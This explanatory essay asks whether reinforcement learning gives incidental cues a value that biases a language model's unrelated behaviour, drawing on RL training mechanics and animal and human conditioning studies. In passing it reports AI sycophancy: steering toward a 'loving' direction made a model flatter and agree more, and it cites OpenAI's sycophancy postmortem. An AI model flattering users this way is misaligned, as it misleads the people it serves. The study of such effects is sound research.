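# Does reinforcement learning give incidental cues a value that biases a language model's unrelated behavior?

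## Valence, cues and how language models are trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, apply these methods late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They often work well on the behavior they target, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. They also affect behavior that nobody scored, and researchers disagree about why.

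Animal studies give one possible reason to expect incidental cues to bias unrelated behavior. A sound or light that has regularly come before food can change how an animal does a quite different task, even though no one rewarded the animal for behaving differently there. To see how this might apply to a language model, suppose a developer trains one on arithmetic problems, some of which have a small triangle in the margin, and the model happens to earn high scores whenever the triangle is there. The triangle has nothing to do with the arithmetic. Later the same triangle appears above a request for travel advice or a doubtful claim that a user wants confirmed. Does the model now comply more readily, answer more confidently, or agree with the user more than it would have without the triangle?

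The triangle is an incidental cue, a feature that is present when reward arrives but did not cause it. A page format or a turn of phrase can also be an incidental cue. If pairing with reward gives the cue its own positive or negative pull, psychologists call that pull conditioned value.

### Valence and two kinds of learning

Valence is the positive or negative value that a state or stimulus has for a system. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) separates valence from feeling, although everyday use links them. A state has functional valence if it plays the causal role of a pleasant or unpleasant state, whether or not anything experiences it. Much of that role is motivational. Positive valence leads a system to continue, approach or repeat something, and negative valence leads it to stop, avoid or withdraw from it. In this sense, a claim that a cue has valence is about its effects on behavior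 and doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

Weaker things are easily mistaken for valence. Williams points out that a model might judge something to be valuable, or portray a happy character, without having any state that moves it to seek more or less of anything. A cheerful tone after the triangle appears would therefore be poor evidence that the triangle had gained value. A change in what the model chooses, continues or abandons would be better evidence.

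Psychologists distinguish two ways in which animals learn from reward. In Pavlovian learning, a cue predicts an outcome that doesn't depend on what the animal does. For example, a dog comes to salivate at a tone that is regularly followed by food. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on the animal's response. For example, a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it delivers food. Training a language model looks purely instrumental, since developers reward responses and the triangle is merely present, but Pavlovian learning may also occur along the way.

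### What spillover can mean

Spillover is a change in behavior on tasks or in contexts that training did not target. The term covers at least three different events.

A trained response can spread to settings where it was not rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that the company rewarded only under a "Nerdy" personality setting, but that also grew without the setting. Alternatively, a cue can acquire value, so that the triangle changes responses that were never trained in its presence. Or the model's general state can change, making it bolder or more hesitant whether or not the triangle is present. One name for such a state is *functional welfare*. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* uses the term, roughly, for the ways of behaving that show whether a model registers itself as succeeding or failing at its goals.

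These three events have different effects. Removing the triangle should abolish any effect of its value but not a general change of state. A response that has spread is recognizable because it is the same behavior that earned the reward, whereas acquired value and altered states can affect behavior that looks nothing like it. One training run could produce all three, so a report that "training on X changed Y" does little to show which occurred.

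### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and applies supervised fine-tuning, training it to reproduce good example responses without using rewards. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI rates them using reward signals. The model is then updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

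The rating can come from a reward model, a separate model that learns to score responses. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The rating can also come from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. OpenAI combines many signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

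A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes each next token as an action and the text so far as the state. In the setting it studies, only the whole sequence receives a score. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the weights.

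Many training runs also penalize the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This penalty should prevent some spillover. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it has become less common, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit it.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The rule that turns scores into updates is the policy gradient. For one response it reads

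$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the response more likely. It is a sum over the response's tokens $y_t$, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response scored than expected for that prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

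Subtracting an expected score, or baseline, makes the updates less noisy. As long as the baseline $b(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it does not alter the average update, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

This identity applies to the triangle. In a purely Pavlovian setup, the model earns a point whenever the triangle is on the page, whatever it writes. The reward then depends only on the prompt, as a baseline does, so the average update is zero, and the plain policy gradient has no term for learning that a cue goes with reward.

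Actual training can differ from the average. Clay and colleagues trained two models with random rewards, and the models still changed. Random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts could improve performance there if the model already tended to answer correctly, while random rewards on a broad mix of prompts degraded performance. The result does not show that these changes were tied to a particular cue.

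### GRPO, with one group worked through

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It finds the expected score by sampling. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

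For example, a model might produce a group of four responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" with the triangle in the margin. One response gives 102 and scores 1, while the other three are wrong and score 0. The mean score is 0.25, so the correct response is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The standard deviation is 0.5 if the program divides by $G-1$, which gives advantages of 1.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for each wrong one. Dividing by $G$ instead gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate. The four advantages sum to zero under both conventions.

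The triangle was on the page for all four responses, so subtracting the mean removes anything it contributed to the average score. Suppose problems with triangles are easy and all four responses are correct. Then every $r_i$ equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and a small constant in the denominator keeps the program from dividing zero by zero. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that in such groups the learning signal can vanish or, if the standard deviation is near zero, explode. So a cue that reliably accompanies success ordinarily goes with less learning.

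Incidental features of the response, however, can be reinforced, because GRPO normally gives every token of a response the same advantage. If the correct response opened with a needless "Certainly", that word receives the same advantage of 1.5 as the digits of the answer. The word becomes more likely if only the correct response opened with it, but if the wrong responses did too, their negative advantages would roughly cancel the positive one. The effect is larger when correct responses are rare. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question, and if only one were correct, every token in it, including the incidental words, would have an advantage of about 7.9.

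Prompt tokens get no such push because training programs mask them out of the calculation, so the model does not learn to write triangles. But the probability of each response token depends on the whole prompt, so an update can change how the model processes and responds to the triangle. For example, the model could learn to answer tersely when the prompt contains a triangle. The triangle would then control a response that training had rewarded, which is a weaker effect than having a value that carries over to unrelated responses, such as travel advice.

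### Where the reward is, and what a critic predicts

Pavlovian learning in animals depends on an outcome that the learner itself registers, such as the taste of food. A language model in training normally receives nothing comparable, because the score goes to the program that updates the weights and does not appear in the text the model reads. Williams points out that such a reward is external to the model and changes the weights directly, with no need for an internal representation in between. However, some multi-turn tasks print points, or remarks such as "That's right", into the conversation, and a model can then register the outcome as it would any other text. Even without such feedback, a model may form its own estimate of whether it is succeeding.

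Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, has something closer to it. PPO gets its expected score from a critic, a learned predictor that estimates at every token how much reward is still to come, so tokens in one response can get different amounts of credit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a response whose final score is 0.73. The critic's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token shown to 0.73 at the last, so the advantage, which is the final score minus the prediction at that token, falls from 0.28 to zero.

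If responses to prompts with triangles tend to get high rewards, a critic can learn to predict more reward as soon as a triangle appears, which is essentially Pavlovian learning. But PPO subtracts this prediction when it computes the advantage, so a triangle that raises the prediction lowers the advantage of whatever the policy writes next. The critic is also typically a separate network about as large as the policy, and users of the finished model never interact with it. GRPO has no critic, partly to save memory and partly because a critic that is accurate at every token is hard to train when, as *DeepSeekMath* notes, usually only the last token receives a score. In a model trained with GRPO, any value that a cue acquired would have to form inside the policy itself.

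### Activations, directions and steering

To look for such a value, researchers examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for every token. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To find one, researchers average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. They can then measure how strongly new text activates the direction. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs, and see how its behavior changes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, whose work Williams reviews, derived directions for 171 emotion concepts from short stories and found that steering toward "loving" made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree.

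Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behavior, but it is harder to establish whether the model relies on that direction without steering. Williams cites work by Gilg and colleagues in which steering along a "preference" direction changed which task a model picked, but deleting the direction barely changed the choices it made without steering. In a larger model, the steering had no effect.

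### Four accounts

Researchers have proposed four explanations of why training on a narrow task changes unrelated behavior. The first is that reward acts on a general sense of good and bad that the model already has. Han and colleagues (2026) infer this in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* from models they trained in a maze of neutral symbols. The second is that reward strengthens whatever features happen to accompany it, and those features then turn up elsewhere. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume the model has a general sense of good and bad. The third, the persona account, is that training changes the character the model plays, such as its default helpful assistant, and the character's other habits change with it. The fourth is that reinforcement learning has little effect on unrelated behavior, and most of the side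 effects people attribute to it come from other stages of training, such as supervised fine-tuning.

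## How reward cues change unrelated behavior in animals

The most direct evidence that a reward cue can change behavior that was never rewarded in its presence comes from a procedure called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. The psychologist William Estes ran an early version in 1943. *Motivational control of habits* describes a common form with three phases. In Pavlovian training, rats hear a high tone when food pellets arrive and a low tone when a sugar solution arrives, regardless of what they do. In instrumental training, no tones play, and the rats learn that the left lever produces pellets and the right lever produces sugar solution. In the transfer test, the levers are available and the tones play from time to time, but no food arrives. Rats press the pellet lever more while the pellet tone is playing, although they were never rewarded for pressing during a tone.

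Withholding food during the test prevents the rats from learning there that pressing the lever produces food when a tone is on. A transfer test is any test that presents a trained cue during a task the animal learned separately. *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer* (Holmes, Marchand and Coutureau, 2010) reports meta-analyses in which the size of the effect varied with the order and amount of the two kinds of training. The size also depends on competition between responses, since a rat that runs to the food cup when the tone starts is not pressing the lever.

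### Specific and general transfer

*Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (Campese and Laurent, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the effect. In specific transfer, a cue for one outcome guides the animal toward actions that earn that outcome and away from actions that earn a different one. In general transfer, a cue energizes any action that earns an outcome of the same broad kind, pleasant or unpleasant. For example, a sound that signals one food may make a hungry rat work more for another.

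Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, measured both forms in the same rats. They used three foods: pellets, a sucrose solution and a solution of polycose, another carbohydrate. Each rat could earn two of these by pressing levers. In ten sessions of Pavlovian training, a tone, a white noise and a clicker each accompanied one of the three foods. Two sounds therefore signaled foods that the levers produced, and the third signaled a food that neither lever had produced. If the third sound increased pressing, it could not have done so by reminding the rat of the food a particular lever produced.

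Before training, the researchers had destroyed cells in some rats' amygdala, a brain structure important for emotional learning. Twelve rats that had sham surgery showed both forms of transfer. Ten rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala showed only general transfer, and ten with damage to the amygdala's central nucleus showed only specific transfer. So the two forms seem to depend on separate processes.

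The groups were small, though, and the separation was imperfect, because the rats with central damage also showed somewhat weaker specific transfer than the sham group. The paper reports the difference in general transfer between these two groups as significant, but the printed figure is "p < 0.38", which is probably a misprint. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* reviews other experiments that support the division, in which general transfer depended on the core of the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, and specific transfer depended on its shell.

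*Triggering Avoidance* found a similar division in people working to avoid something unpleasant. Specific transfer changed which response they made but not its force, while general transfer changed the force but not the choice.

### When the outcome has lost its worth

A natural explanation of transfer is that the cue makes the animal want the food. Researchers can test this by devaluing the food beforehand, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. Devaluing a food reduces ordinary lever pressing for it. After Corbit and Balleine gave rats with intact amygdalas an hour's free access to one food, the rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever, even though neither lever produced anything during the test. If specific transfer worked by making the animal want the food, a cue for a devalued food should also stop increasing presses on the lever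 for that food.

Several experiments found that specific transfer does not depend on whether the animal still wants the food. Peter Holland reported in 2004 that rats with an aversion to a food still pressed more for it when its cue was on, and Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had found the same years before. Corbit and Balleine suggest that specific transfer may therefore depend on the information a cue carries and not on its motivational effects. On this view, the cue reminds the rat of a particular food, and that memory prompts the action that produces the food. Specific transfer would then be a poor example of conditioned value, because the cue changes behavior whether or not the rat wants the food.

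General transfer is a better candidate, but the evidence about devaluation conflicts. According to *The three principles of action*, Holland found that devaluation reduced neither form of transfer, whereas Corbit and colleagues found that it reduced general transfer but not specific transfer. The paper suggests that a difference in training explains most of the conflict. Holland used an interval schedule, in which a press earns food only after some time has passed. Such schedules tend to produce habits, which animals keep up even when the outcome has lost its value. But this doesn't explain the results for one of Holland's groups, in which devaluation reduced ordinary pressing but not general transfer.

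The human results are also mixed. In *Triggering Avoidance*, devaluation affected neither form of transfer. In *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues (2019) discuss several experiments in which devaluation also did not affect specific transfer. Some researchers took this as evidence of an automatic association, but devaluation did weaken specific transfer in other, similar experiments.

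### Sign-tracking and the pull of the cue itself

A cue can also become attractive in its own right. Suppose a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds and food then drops into a tray elsewhere. Some rats go to the tray and wait (goal-tracking). Others approach and handle the lever (sign-tracking), although touching it has no effect on the food.

Flagel, Clark and colleagues, in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), compared two lines of rats bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in a new place. The more active line consistently sign-tracked and the less active line consistently goal-tracked. Both lines learned at the same rate, which suggests that the lever predicted food equally well for both. Control rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times learned neither response.

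The researchers then gave the rats a new task without food. Poking the nose into one hole made the lever appear briefly, while poking into another hole did nothing. Both lines preferred the hole that produced the lever, and both poked into it more than control rats of their own line did. The difference from controls was larger in the sign-trackers (p = 0.04). The lever had become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning a cue that can strengthen a new response. This is better evidence of acquired value than faster lever pressing in a transfer test, because the rats were working to obtain the cue.

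Flagel and colleagues also recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward, in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Over six sessions, the sign-trackers released more and more dopamine when the lever appeared and less and less when the food arrived. The goal-trackers showed no such shift. Each line had only five rats, but ordinary laboratory rats that were sign-trackers or goal-trackers showed the same patterns.

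In another experiment, the researchers gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, then tested them without the drug in an eighth. Rats from the sign-tracking line had not learned to approach the lever. Rats from the goal-tracking line went to the tray as readily as rats that had received only saline.

These results bear on a long dispute over what dopamine does. According to a widely held theory, dopamine signals prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and the brain uses this signal to learn what predicts reward. Flagel and colleagues argue that dopamine cannot be a universal teaching signal, since goal-trackers learned without it. They propose that it gives cues their motivational pull. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a recent review, also concludes that the evidence fits the motivational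 theory better.

The contrast between the two kinds of rat may be less sharp than it appeared. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* found that learning to goal-track also requires D1 dopamine receptors, and that only the role of D2 receptors differed between the two behaviors. This qualifies the claim about dopamine more than the claim that a cue can predict reward reliably without becoming strongly attractive.

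Sign-tracking may also persist after the food loses its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports this result, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that later work by Derman and colleagues disputes it.

### Attention to formerly rewarded colors

A reward cue can interfere with a person's task even when the person knows the cue is irrelevant. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 people search displays for a red or green target and report whether a line inside it was vertical or horizontal. Correct responses usually earned five cents for one color and one cent for the other. The color did not determine which answer was right, so the size of the payment depended on the color rather than the answer.

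After 1,008 trials, the payments stopped and the task changed. Participants now had to find the one odd shape among six, and the researchers told them to ignore color. On half the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. People responded more slowly on those trials, and most slowly when the shape had the color that used to earn more. The researchers repeated the experiment on 24 new people with only 240 training trials and doubled payments, then retested 19 of them 4 to 21 days later.

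| Training | No formerly rewarded color | Low-value color | High-value color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| 240 trials, 4–21 days earlier | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The slowdown is small, about 16 milliseconds or 2.5% of the response time, and error rates did not change reliably. But it appeared after short training and was still present an average of nearly nine days later. People who could hold less visual information in mind were more susceptible, with a correlation of about −0.47 in both experiments.

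To test whether practice in looking for the colors could explain the result, Anderson and colleagues gave ten more people the same training for a flat fee, without feedback about money on each trial. The colors then had no detectable effect, though ten people are too few to rule out a small effect of practice. In the original experiment, money had rewarded the act of looking at red and green, so the colors might have triggered a trained response without gaining any value of their own.

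Later experiments tested whether a reward cue distracts people who were never trained to look at it. In *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*, by Le Pelley and colleagues, a colored shape signaled how much a correct answer would earn but was never the target, so participants had no reason to look at it. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* found that a reward signal can later distract people who never learned to shift their attention toward it. The colors distracted people in both studies, which makes a Pavlovian explanation more likely.

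### Value that spreads to items that were never rewarded

Reward can even change preferences for things that were not present when it was given, as Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) showed in *Preference by Association*. *Temporal structure in associative retrieval* describes a slightly modified version of their task. People first watch a series of images in which each photograph comes just before a particular abstract pattern. They then learn that some patterns earn money and others do not. Finally, they choose between photographs, none of which has been paired with money. People tend to prefer the photographs whose partner patterns earned money, even though they report no awareness of the pairs when asked afterward.

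*Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation* reports a replication in which 30 people chose rewarded images over unrewarded ones about 74% of the time. About 65% of the time, they also favored never-rewarded images whose partners had been rewarded, compared with 50% expected by chance (p = 0.017). Rats show a similar effect. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, 21 rats heard sound A before sound B and sound C before sound D, and then learned that only B predicted food. When the researchers later played A and C, the rats went to the food cup modestly more during A (p = 0.044).

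Value may spread from one item to another, or the chooser may work it out at the time of the choice. Wimmer and Shohamy favor the first explanation. In their brain scans, giving people money reactivated memories of the associated photographs, and activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, predicted the later bias. But a rat could also reason, in effect, that A leads to B and B leads to food. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* interprets its results this way.

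Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy, in *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences* (2025), found that people sometimes link their memories before a choice arises, but wait until the moment of choice when the options have more associations. If people infer the preference at the time of choice, the photograph need not have any stored conditioned value of its own.

Experiments on evaluative conditioning measure liking more directly. Researchers repeatedly show people something neutral, such as an unfamiliar face or a made-up word, together with something pleasant or unpleasant, then ask how much they like the neutral item. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that the pairings shifted liking by about half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.52). The effect was larger in people who had noticed which items were paired. But these ratings are weaker evidence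 of spillover than a change in a separate task, because people can report liking something more without behaving differently elsewhere.

### Mood after an unrelated win

Reward can also influence later behavior without any particular cue, by changing a person's mood. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, had people play two slot machine games. The games used different machines with similar chances of paying out, and people learned about them by trial and error. Between the games, a wheel of fortune unrelated to the machines gave each person a win or a loss of $7. At the end, people chose between machines from the first game and machines from the second.

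*Mood as Representation of Momentum* summarizes a finding among participants who reported unstable moods: those who had won on the wheel later preferred machines from the second game, which they had played in a better mood, while those who had lost preferred machines from the first. The wheel also changed how strongly their striatum responded to rewards in the second game. Eldar and Niv describe this as positive feedback, in which mood changes how good an outcome seems and the outcome then affects mood. A payout received in a good mood would raise a machine's value more than the same payout normally would.

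This effect does not seem to occur in everyone. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* used a similar wheel with wins and losses of £7 to £9, and found that SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, caused positive mood to affect learning. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* reports two studies in which the wheel changed people's mood but not how well they learned which options paid off more often. Their preferences still differed 24 and 48 hours later. So a brief change of mood can affect later choices without noticeably changing how well people learn at the time.

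### Rewarded effort

*Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) reviewed research on animals and people and concluded that rewarding effort helps produce lasting differences in how hard individuals work. Earning a reward for hard physical or mental work, or for putting up with something unpleasant, can increase effort on different tasks. Eisenberger explains this by treating the sensation of effort as a cue. Effort is normally unpleasant, but if reward regularly follows it, the sensation gains some reward value and becomes less unpleasant. Because much the same sensation accompanies any hard task, the effect can carry over to tasks that have nothing else in common.

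In *Effects of social values, effort training, and goal structure on task persistence*, college students first solved either easy or difficult math and perception problems, then worked on hard anagrams under cooperative or competitive goals. How much past reward for effort raised their persistence on the anagrams depended on their values and the goal. Cooperative students persisted more under a cooperative goal, individualistic students persisted more under a competitive one, and competitive students did about equally well under both.

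A simpler explanation of the pattern is that students who have just succeeded by working hard might expect effort to succeed again, without finding it any less unpleasant. Either this expectation or the change in value that Eisenberger proposes could make them persist longer, so longer persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Effects of a cue and effects of a state

Even general transfer is tied to a specific cue, if the test is whether the effect goes away when the cue does. "General" refers only to the range of actions that the cue affects. In Corbit and Balleine's experiment with three foods, all groups pressed at similar rates when no sound was playing, between about 2.5 and 3.6 times a minute. They measured transfer as the increase above that rate when a sound came on.

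Value-driven attention is also specific to particular cues, because people were slower on trials that contained a formerly rewarded color. Sign-tracking is directed at a particular lever. In the replication, the preference for never-rewarded photographs did not extend to photographs whose partners had earned nothing.

The mood effect starts from a general state, since the outcome of the draw changed how much people valued whatever machines they played next, even though the wheel did not appear in the second game. By the final test, this difference in value was tied to particular machines. Someone who saw only those last choices could easily conclude that the machines had paid out differently, when the difference was in the players' mood.

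Learned industriousness is harder to classify as the effect of a cue or of a general state. It affects many tasks, as a general state would, but Eisenberger attributes it to a cue that all those tasks share, the sensation of effort. Removing the cue would not show which explanation is right, because a hard task without the sensation of effort is no longer hard.

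## Why most incidental cues gain little value in animals

In most of the experiments on tones, levers and colors, the cue was the best predictor of reward that the animal or person had. For example, a tone was the only sign that pellets were coming. When a cue is incidental, something else usually predicts the reward already. Starting in the late 1960s, psychologists found that animals may learn little about such a cue, even if it accompanies the outcome many times.

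Many researchers once thought that pairing two events was enough to associate them, as Siegel and Allan (1996) recount in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. Robert Rescorla tested this in 1968 with rats that heard tones and received shocks. The chance of a shock during a tone was 0.4 in every group, but the chance of a shock when no tone was playing ranged from 0 to 0.4 across groups. Rats that received shocks only during tones came to fear the tone. Rats that were equally likely to receive a shock without the tone showed almost no fear of it, even though tone and shock had been paired just as often.

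Many of these experiments used shock because fear is easy to measure, but similar effects occur with food.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns about a cue on each trial. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call it the most influential theory in the field. For a cue X, the rule is

$$\Delta V_X = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V).$$

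$V_X$ is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, and $\Delta V_X$ is the change in that strength on one trial. The learning rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ depends on how noticeable the cue is and $\beta$ depends on the outcome. $\lambda$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is higher for a larger outcome and zero when there is no outcome. $\sum V$ is the combined strength of all the cues present.

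The part in parentheses is the prediction error. Earlier theories compared $\lambda$ with the strength of each cue separately, so a cue could gain strength regardless of what accompanied it. Because Rescorla and Wagner added the strengths together, cues in their theory compete for strength.

Suppose that $\alpha\beta$ is 0.3 for every cue and $\lambda$ is 1. Cue A alone comes before food for ten trials. It gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the second, and after the tenth its strength is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.97. Then an incidental cue X appears beside A, followed by the same food. The prediction error is only 0.028, so X and A each gain about 0.0085 on their first trial together, which leaves less error for the next. X never gains more than about 0.014 in total, however long the training continues.

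If A and X had appeared together from the start, each would have gained 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and each would have approached 0.5. X can therefore end up with very different strengths after the same number of pairings.

The rule also explains Rescorla's result if the cage counts as a cue. Shocks without a tone make the cage a stronger predictor of shock, which leaves less for the tone to predict.

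Associative strength differs from conditioned value. The goal-tracking rats learned that the lever predicted food but were not strongly attracted to it. So high associative strength does not guarantee that a cue will acquire value from the reward, although a cue with low associative strength has little basis for acquiring it.

Siegel and Allan note that the rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a method for training neural networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. A language model has many layers, so the equivalence does not establish how it would divide credit among cues.

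### Blocking and relative validity

The best-known evidence that cues compete comes from Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967, published in a book in 1969). Rats pressed a bar for food. From time to time a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes, followed by a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

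| Training | Median ratio when the light came on alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials; then noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |

The light preceded shock eight times in the first two groups, but only the first group feared it. The second group, which already knew that the noise meant shock, reacted to the light much like rats that had never experienced it with shock. Kamin called this effect blocking.

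Kamin first suspected that the rats had not noticed the light. But 106 of 153 rats trained on the noise were less frightened the first time something new accompanied it, which suggests that they had noticed. Kamin then proposed that animals learn about an outcome only if it surprises them, an idea that the Rescorla-Wagner rule expresses as prediction error. A more sensitive test found that the rats had learned a little about the light, apparently all of it on the first trial with both cues. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* (Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez, 2018) reports blocking in crickets too.

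Wagner and colleagues showed in 1968 that a cue can gain less value because of another cue, even if the other cue wasn't trained first. In their relative validity experiment, cue X always appeared with either cue A or cue B, and reward followed X half the time. For one group of animals, reward always followed X with A and never followed X with B. For the other group, reward followed each pair half the time. The first group later responded less to X alone. Reward had followed X equally often in both groups, but the first group had a better predictor in A.

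The simplest form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this result. If $\beta$ is the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials and the cues are equally noticeable, X ends up with a strength of about 0.33 in both groups. If $\beta$ is twice as large on rewarded trials, X's final strength is still about 0.33 in the first group but about 0.44 in the second. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a program for simulating theories of conditioning, lets users set the two values of $\beta$ separately for this reason.

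### Fifteen failures to replicate blocking

Blocking is a well-known effect, but it does not always replicate. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on mice and rats in three laboratories. None of the experiments found a significant effect, and the combined data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. For the last experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and closely followed a published procedure, using 60 rats.

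These failures matter here because X was redundant, much as an incidental cue would be. In most of the experiments, animals responded strongly to X even though A already predicted the outcome. In the last experiment, the rats in both groups hardly responded to X, although they could learn about it when it appeared alone. Maes and colleagues infer that the other cue had weakened the response to X, whether or not the rats had already learned about that cue.

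Maes and colleagues also criticize the comparison groups in some earlier studies. Their comparison animals first learned about a different cue, B, so both groups had the same amount of training. Kamin's main comparison group had no such training, so it had received only eight shocks by the test, while the blocking group had received 24.

Soto argues in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2017) that most of the failures are unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, A and X were both sounds or both lights. Several newer theories hold that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single pattern, which weakens blocking. In three other experiments, the comparison animals barely responded to X, so blocking could hardly reduce the response further. Soto suggests that the remaining two experiments, both on mice, may have failed by chance or because the tone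 was much more noticeable than the light.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues point out in their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, that other researchers have found blocking with cues of the same kind. The theories predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the cues as a single pattern to an extreme degree, and the theories don't specify when that happens. Maes and colleagues also estimate that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking. If so, the chance that all ten would miss it is at most about six in a million. But the 70% estimate relies on effect sizes from published studies, which may be exaggerated if journals favor successful experiments.

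Both sides accept that blocking is real and depends on the conditions. Soto adds that relative validity and Rescorla's experiment also support the idea that cues compete. On this evidence, redundant cues tend to gain less strength, but we can't assume that any particular one will gain almost none.

### Responses that happen to come before reward

A reward might also strengthen whatever an animal happens to be doing when the reward arrives. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner reported giving hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of their behavior. Nearly every bird developed a ritual, such as turning counterclockwise. Skinner argued that conditioning depends only on the order and timing of a response and a reward, so food would strengthen whatever the bird had just done. The bird would then repeat that behavior more often, so the next food would be more likely to arrive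 during it.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the pigeons did throughout each interval. Early in the interval, the birds did various things that rarely coincided with food. Later, they settled into a different activity, usually pecking. According to Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, one pigeon regularly did something else just before food arrived, until pecking abruptly replaced that response. The bird had seldom pecked in earlier sessions, but pecking remained its main response for the next 29 sessions. The other five pigeons made similar switches. If accidental reward had controlled the birds' behavior, the earlier response should have grown stronger.

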